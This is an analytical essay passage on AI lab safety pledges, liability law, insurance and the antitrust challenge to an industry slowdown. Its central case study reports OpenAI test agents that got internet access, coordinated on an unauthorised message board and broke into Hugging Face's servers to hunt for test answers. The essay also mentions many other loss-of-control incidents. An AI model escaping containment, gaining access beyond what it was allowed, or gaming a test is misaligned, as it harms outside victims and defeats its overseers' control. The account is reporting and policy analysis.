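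A lab can also use the argument when it is false. If four labs each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. Staff who would lose their jobs or fortunes in a long pause have an interest in believing that their lab is the most careful. The board's approval is a weak check on this, because the directors are responsible for the same company.

### What an unconditional promise could have done

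Some of the pledge's value came from the belief that it had no exceptions. A company warns others much more convincingly by giving up revenue from a product it considers too dangerous than by publishing a worrying report and releasing the product anyway. Williams and Freund think such a pause could have prompted other companies or governments to act. They expect that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would pause.

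Karnofsky replies that the warning would probably come too early to persuade anyone. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous either. This had already happened with biological weapons. More than nine months after switching on the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist, he argues, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a draw. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a proposal of that kind in September 2026.)

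This is a good objection to pausing automatically at the first sign of danger, but a weaker one to a pledge with a higher threshold, such as a model having already caused serious harm outside the company. Karnofsky agrees that a pause by one company could sometimes be right, and has a private document on when. He doesn't want to make it a promise because he doubts that anyone can define those circumstances in advance. But if the circumstances stay private, rivals and governments can't prepare for such a pause or notice when one is overdue.

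Other critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Commenting on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments. However, Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he writes that he always expected companies to revise them. He wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong.

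That standard would weaken every later promise. People who rely on a pledge when choosing an employer or deciding whether to support a law need to know that the company will keep it even after changing its mind. Still, Williams and Freund prefer an openly weaker policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Anthropic replies that it is working on policy proposals but that Washington now puts competitiveness first.

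### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Williams and Freund observe that under its earlier policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the current policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. For a highly capable model, assuming Anthropic has no clear lead, the two policies compare as follows.

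| Evidence about rivals | Before 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All are careful | Strong safeguards or a pause | Match the rivals, delaying if necessary |
| At least one is careless | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Unclear | Strong safeguards or a pause | No duty to delay |

The last row may well be the usual case. Karnofsky notes that it is hard to learn about competitors' safeguards, or about models they use only internally. He opposed a promise to pause whenever such evidence was missing, because it could force a very costly delay that nobody thought useful. He thinks the new commitments mostly signal good intentions, and that solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

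The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles Anthropic's earlier approach. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to Anthropic's new approach. It recommends some measures to the whole industry, and Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

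OpenAI requires itself to stay more careful than the rival, which limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards had a score from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 5. OpenAI could drop to 6, but the rival could not use the same rule to drop below 5, because it is already the less careful of the two. Without that requirement, each could cite the other's last reduction as a reason for its own. But no such score exists, and each company could sincerely believe that its own safeguards were better.

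Conditional promises can also raise standards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's precaution that works much better than its own and costs no more, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. A promise to accept a costly delay if others do the same is more ambitious, but two labs that each promise to hold back once the other does can both race forever without breaking their word. If each instead promises to hold back until it sees the other racing, both start out careful, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy.

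Either kind of promise works only if the rivals want joint restraint. Version 3.0 describes a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes that he does not see the race as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a pause, but it would still prefer joint restraint to a race. If Karnofsky means that some companies would rather race than have everyone hold back, they resemble Fudenberg and Koh's firms at low levels of hazard. No offer from Anthropic will change such companies' behaviour, and only a binding rule or evidence that the danger is greater than they think could do so.

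## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: who pays for harm to outsiders

Liability law decides who pays for the accidents that pledges and pauses fail to prevent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not sue, even though OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible and it could easily have paid for the damage.

### What the agents did

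An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online and began looking for the test's answers on other companies' computers.

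From 11 to 13 July, AI agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied private code and data. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

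The attack did not even improve OpenAI's test results. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its tests until 20 July.

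### Who bore the costs

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face responded to the attack by rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials, hiring outside investigators and reporting the intrusion to the police. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets with apparent links to the test.

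| Who | Cost | Known compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Repairs, investigators, staff time, copied code and data | Access to OpenAI's models without the usual filters |
| Its users | Replacing tokens and checking accounts | None |
| Other companies and their customers | Agents used a customer's program on the cloud service Modal and an account on a storage service; the software firm JFrog had flaws to fix | None |
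| Governments | Time of police, investigators and state lawyers | None so far |
| OpenAI | Investigation, new security, delayed research | Bears its own costs |

Nobody has published a dollar total for the harm. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents did and to give developers $100 million worth of computing power for building defences, as Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. He requested that sum on behalf of a whole community, so it is a poor measure of Hugging Face's own losses. In early August, Delangue would say only that talks with OpenAI were going well.

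The users' losses are even harder to recover. Suppose a million of them each spent ten minutes replacing tokens and valued their time at 50 dollars an hour. Together they would have lost about 8.3 million dollars, but each would have lost only about 8 dollars, too little to justify suing alone. A class action could combine their claims, but the lawyers would first have to show that each user had lost something a court recognises.

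OpenAI wrote that its response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Its own losses may well have been larger than Hugging Face's. If so, it already had a strong selfish reason to prevent this accident, and its failure to do so suggests it misjudged the risk. Making a company pay for more of the harm does not help much if the company believes the harm will not happen.

### The other outsiders

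Test agents also reached outsiders other than Hugging Face in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software, in May, and also got into Australian government websites, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. One of the Australian sites was the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Other OpenAI agents probed US government sites. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and Google disclosed similar incidents. According to a lawsuit described in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. Most people affected by the other cases, if any, may not know it.

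### Who goes to court

Delangue said he saw no malicious intent. He also told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the means nor the desire for a long legal fight with a large AI developer, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian news report. His comment illustrates a general weakness of liability law, which depends on victims to enforce it. A victim may be too small to sue or may need the other company's goodwill.

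Two others have sued instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST was not hacked itself, but it claims the right to sue because it had to spend staff time and money on the incident. It accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

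LASST is asking only for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, not for damages. The law already forbids such entry, but an order would let a judge punish the next break-in more quickly. OpenAI would still have to work out for itself how to run a safe test. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that its testing endangers the public and is therefore a public nuisance. He wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has found.

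Confiscating the profit from a dangerous practice removes the motive only if the state is sure to catch the company. If skipping precautions saves a company $10 million and it has a one in four chance of having to hand the money back, it still gains $7.5 million on average.

### Negligence and strict liability

To win damages for negligence, Hugging Face would have had to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the break-in, and that Hugging Face suffered a loss. American judges sometimes decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. If monitoring the tests would have cost $2 million and lowered the chance of a $50 million break-in by 10 percentage points, it would have prevented $5 million in expected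 harm, and leaving it out would have been negligent under this test.

OpenAI's own account would help a plaintiff. In late May, a team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to one of the hacking tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others.

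OpenAI could argue that the agents used flaws nobody knew about, and that no earlier attack of this kind had shown what to expect. It could add that Hugging Face's software also had flaws and that some users had left their credentials on public pages. Under most US states' shared-fault rules, a court that put a fifth of the blame on the victim would cut the victim's damages by a fifth. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Grande (2026) reported in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. After the warnings in May and June, California's argument seems the better one, at least on whether some kind of break-in was foreseeable.

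Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents caused the loss. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but it is unclear whether hacking tests on powerful models qualify.

The choice of rule also affects how many risky tests a company runs. Suppose each test is worth 6,000 dollars to a lab but does an average of 10,000 dollars of harm to outsiders, even with reasonable care. A careful lab owes nothing under negligence and keeps testing, but it would stop under strict liability. However, outsiders who know the lab will pay for all the harm have less reason to fix their own security, unless the court reduces their damages for neglecting it.

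Since January 2026, the California law AB 316 has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains why LASST relies on it. But the law does not make companies strictly liable, so a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The state's anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a computer without permission, and OpenAI can reply that it did not know what its agents were doing.

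Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under federal hacking law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a student, Robert Morris, released onto the early internet in 1988. Morris was convicted, but he had released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that carelessness about an agent can amount to intent.

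### Proving who did it

Causation was unusually easy to establish because OpenAI investigated itself and announced the result. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model had attacked it. The two companies made the connection when they found they had records of the same stolen credentials. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still have identified OpenAI, because its own investigation found the address of an OpenAI system, but a less capable victim might not have.

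A victim who knows which company was responsible still has to show that better precautions would have prevented the harm, and most of that evidence is on the company's own computers. Clubic's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* contrasts this with aviation, where a crashed plane's flight recorder goes to investigators rather than the manufacturer. According to The Decoder, METR said after the incident that a full inquiry into why agents misbehave could take weeks or months and would have to examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour.

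When victims can prove their case only some of the time, ordinary damages are too low to deter. If a company causes 10 million dollars of harm but pays only one time in four, its expected bill is 2.5 million. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the harm whenever a victim wins.

### Damages that come too late

Liability discourages harm mostly through the threat of damages, and delay weakens that threat. A court usually can't act until someone has been harmed, and the case can then take years. If a company values money a year from now at 10 per cent less than money today, 100 million dollars in damages due in five years matters to it about as much as 60 million due now. Labs release new models every few months, and the managers who made a decision may have left by the time a jury rules on it.

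The damages from a very large accident would also be more than the company could pay, and a firm in that position, called judgement-proof, considers only the part it can lose. OpenAI could pay for the harm to Hugging Face, but it called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. An award that only repaid Hugging Face would leave out the larger accidents that the same carelessness could have caused.

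### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, tries to solve this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts cannot make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves nobody to sue, so Weil wants them to add punitive damages when a similar failure does limited harm. The damages would be high enough to cover the harm that the company risked and could never have paid for.

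Suppose that a way of running tests has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a contained accident that costs 50 million dollars, and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 1 trillion. The company can pay at most 100 billion, so a catastrophe would leave 900 billion unpaid. Contained accidents are a hundred times as likely as catastrophes, so after each one the court would add a hundredth of that unpaid sum, or 9 billion dollars, in punitive damages to the 50 million in compensation.

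Suppose a precaution would halve both risks. It would save the company about 5 million dollars a year in expected payments without punitive damages, and about 50 million with them. The precaution is also worth about 50 million a year to society.

That result depends on the precaution reducing both risks. If it halved only the chance of catastrophe, the company would still save just 5 million a year, because it would have as many contained accidents as before. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the large danger. The award is also only as accurate as the estimated chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 0.001 per cent, the right award would be 900 million dollars, and no jury could tell which estimate was correct.

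Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil wants courts to award them without either. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted the attack. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In this example they are 180 times the compensation, so the proposal would probably need new legislation, which courts would have to uphold.

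Weil's scheme would also give labs a powerful reason to hide near misses. OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have if doing so had exposed it to a $9 billion award. If only a third of such accidents became known, the award would have to triple to have the same effect, which would give labs even more reason to hide them. The scheme therefore needs a legal duty to report incidents, with severe penalties for failing to do so.

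### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Another remedy is to require every lab to carry liability insurance, which Weil also supports. The lab then pays a premium every year, whether or not an accident has happened. In the example above, insuring the 100 billion dollars that the company could lose in a catastrophe would cost at least 10 million a year. If better monitoring halved the risk and the premium fell to 5 million, a lab would spend 3 million on the monitoring. If the insurer could not tell careful labs from careless ones, it would charge them all the same, and the lab would not spend the 3 million. So insurance can make a lab more careful only if the insurer can see how the lab runs its tests.

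The usual precedent is nuclear power. In the 1950s no private insurer would cover a severe reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover, so the US government passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today the operator of each reactor site buys about 500 million dollars of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, up to roughly 160 million dollars per reactor. The two layers total about 16 billion dollars. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what further compensation to provide.

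The second layer gives every operator a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. If AI labs had to pay for their rivals' accidents in the same way, they would want to inspect each other's tests. This arrangement would counter one of the forces in Gan's model, where each lab counts only its own share of the danger.

But the United States has more than 90 reactors and only a few frontier labs. If five labs each promised 50 billion dollars, the 250 billion total would cover a twentieth of the 5 trillion dollar accident discussed earlier. The cap also works as a subsidy, since the public pays for any damage above it. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at nearly 190 billion dollars, almost twelve times what the American scheme would pay. A government that copied the scheme for AI would have to collect something in return for the cap, such as a fee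 for the risk it took on or the right to inspect labs.

### Insurance and law in late 2026

For now, some insurers are moving away from covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other firms are selling AI insurance. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, covers losses from AI tools that perform badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. These policies mainly serve businesses that use AI and are much too small to cover a catastrophe at a lab.

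Insurers have good reason to worry about losses that happen together. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance each year of a million-dollar claim, pays about 100 million dollars in a typical year and almost never more than 130 million. If all 10,000 use the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it fails for everyone at once, the average annual cost is still 100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and 10 billion in a year when the model fails.

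In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, but only to individuals and only for products they have put on the market, so an attack on a company by an unreleased model would be excluded for both reasons.

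American states have tried to act before harm occurs. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers. An auditor who looked at internal tests might have asked in June why OpenAI was not monitoring its most dangerous ones. California's SB 813, now law, began in 2025 as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify developers, which would have given those developers a defence against some claims for injury and damage. Under that original plan, a lenient certifier could have attracted the most customers and then shielded them from such claims. Any such scheme would need strict supervision of the certifiers.

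A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Neither inquiry can award damages to Hugging Face, but either could uncover evidence that a private plaintiff would struggle to get.

### Taxes and limits on use

A company pays a tax on risk before anything goes wrong, so the tax does not depend on victims, proof of causation or the company's survival. However, the government needs to know how large the risk is and which uses of AI create it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examine the second problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024).

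In their model, a new technology raises productivity growth but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and if a disaster strikes, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one. It is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs. Firms that ignore part of the harm adopt the technology too quickly. When the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a disaster would then do more harm.

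Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single tax on all industries helps but is generally not enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI customer-service agent is worth 3 dollars an hour to its user and does 1 dollar of expected harm to others, while an AI hacking agent is worth 10 dollars and does 20 dollars of harm. A tax of 5 dollars an hour on both would stop the useful service and allow the harmful one. A tax of 1 dollar on the customer-service agent and 20 dollars on the hacking agent would allow the first and stop the second. If the government is unsure whether the harm from hacking agents is 15 dollars or 50, it can restrict their use, since either figure exceeds the 10 dollars they are worth to the user.

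Most proposals of this kind concern products in use. Neither a sales tax nor a ban on selling hacking agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved and never intended to. A rule to prevent such attacks would have to cover what labs do internally, for example by allowing such tests only on computers with no connection to the outside world.

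### Objections to making labs pay

Many people worry that heavy liability would hold back useful technology. If innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, a lab that had to pay for all the harm it caused would turn down many worthwhile projects. This objection is serious for ordinary products but weaker for an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers, because the break-in benefits nobody.

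OpenAI runs hacking tests to find out which safeguards its models need. If each test exposed a lab to unlimited damages, the lab might run fewer of them and release models it understood less well. A law could reduce this problem by making labs strictly liable for harm outside the test environment while also requiring them to test. Compulsory insurance could leave the industry with fewer companies, because a small company may be unable to afford the cover that a large one can.

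Paying afterwards can't remedy the worst harms. Money can replace servers, but it can't undo the copying of files, and damages for a death go to the survivors. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no court to award damages. Weil's punitive damages are meant for this case, but they require a smaller accident to happen first and someone with the means to sue over it. If the first serious failure is that catastrophe, only measures that take effect beforehand can help.

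## The September 2026 call to slow down, and the lawsuit against it

The most direct precaution against a catastrophe would be for the labs to slow down together. In September 2026, the heads of several labs publicly endorsed this, and six days later four of their customers sued.

### A letter and an essay

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatures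 passed 1,200 within a day.

The signers wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wanted this because the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody could predict how much that would speed up progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A lab loses no sales by supporting such a request. However, labs may race partly because they don't know how seriously the others take the danger, and the letter gave them some evidence of that.

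On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

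Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He believed that current models were worth studying and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's case for pacing depends on the same assumption.

His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

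1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
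3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

Amodei's second step is meant to solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its own pledge in February. The first step is meant to make the second believable, because a lab that has promised to go slowly can show its rivals an evaluator's report instead of asking for their trust.

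### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk, whose AI company now trades as SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

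Musk's version would change much less than Amodei's. If labs kept improving their models at full speed and only delayed selling them, customers would be safer from misuse, but the labs would still be building more dangerous systems in private, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

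President Donald Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

### The White House Accord

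On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them hacking into other systems.
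2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

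OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face if it had properly applied the first two layers to its hacking tests. But the accord has no penalties, and its signers can ignore it without breaking any law. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide with that auditor what to test. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

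The accord also does not limit the speed of development, and Gan finds that audits alone do not slow a race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Buist v. Anthropic

By then the proposal was already being challenged in court. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Buist v. Anthropic). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They accuse the four companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition.

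The plaintiffs say that this makes a subscription worth less. As an invented example, suppose the agreement delays by six months an improvement worth 2 dollars a month to each of 30 million subscribers. Each subscriber loses 12 dollars, for a total of 360 million dollars. Because American antitrust law lets private plaintiffs collect three times their loss, the companies could owe more than a billion dollars. The plaintiffs have also asked the court to stop the alleged agreement.

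The plaintiffs rely on what the executives said in public and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, as Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

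CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes a passage in which Amodei had written that the government need not take part in the labs' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs argue that no such waiver exists, and that by asking for one the companies showed they knew they were coordinating. But a company that asks for permission may simply be careful, and companies would stop asking if courts treated such requests as evidence of guilt.

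The plaintiffs do not claim the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors making the decision among themselves, but not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

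The plaintiffs will first have difficulty showing that there was an agreement. Companies may lawfully do the same thing if each decides for itself, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to state facts in their complaint that suggest an actual agreement. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but OpenAI could have decided to do that alone. Musk said that research would probably not slow, which is hard to read as accepting an offer to slow it. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, although labs can work together on safety tests without agreeing on how fast to proceed.

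The second difficulty is showing a loss. OpenAI paused some training in August and September, but said the reason was its own accidents. Anthropic's development was accelerating that autumn. The press does not seem to have reported any ruling in the case by December 2026.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. They sort agreements into two main groups.

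Some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal in themselves. Courts do not ask whether the price was fair or the rivals meant well, because such agreements are so rarely useful that a full inquiry is not worthwhile. Prosecutors can also treat them as crimes.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have got the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

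It is unclear which treatment a slowdown would receive. An agreement to make less of something usually belongs in the first group, and an agreement to improve a product more slowly affects customers similarly. But judges hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without examining it.

Even the second group may protect the labs less than they hope. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider this argument, because the law does not let an industry defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The plaintiffs in Buist make almost the same point when they write that competitors may not decide that "competition is too dangerous".

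The labs would have a stronger case if their agreement gave customers better products, as a common test for chatbots that flatter users or agents that delete files would. A limit on research speed mainly protects everyone, whether or not they subscribe. Suppose the slowdown in the invented example also lowers the subscriber's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use to assess safety rules, that reduction is worth $1,000 to her, far more than the $12 she loses. But courts are reluctant to weigh a benefit outside the market against a harm inside it, so antitrust law has trouble accounting for the externality that makes the slowdown desirable.

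The courts have some reason for suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls. If they agreed not to compete, each could avoid the expense of better equipment without fearing that a rival would fit it first. The carmakers settled without a trial, so the court never ruled on the accusation. Labs that agreed to slow down "for safety" could likewise end up slowing safety work.

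### A partial shelter for joint research

Congress has eased antitrust law for some kinds of cooperation. A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by their effects rather than treat them as automatically illegal. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of their agreement, anyone who later sues them successfully can collect only the actual loss, not three times that amount. Congress has since extended the law to joint production and, in part, to organisations that set technical standards.

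Three labs could use this law to develop a shared test for dangerous behaviour. But the law does not cover an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, unless they need the restriction to stop a partner misusing confidential information. So it would not cover a promise by the same labs to spend no more than a quarter of their computing power on stronger models, and Gan's common rule is a promise of this kind.

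Labs can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A favourable answer would make a government lawsuit unlikely, but it would not stop subscribers from suing. The president's signature on the accord does not protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by arguing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

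By contrast, companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. If Congress then orders every lab to slow down, a lab that obeys has not conspired with anyone.

### Who should set the pace?

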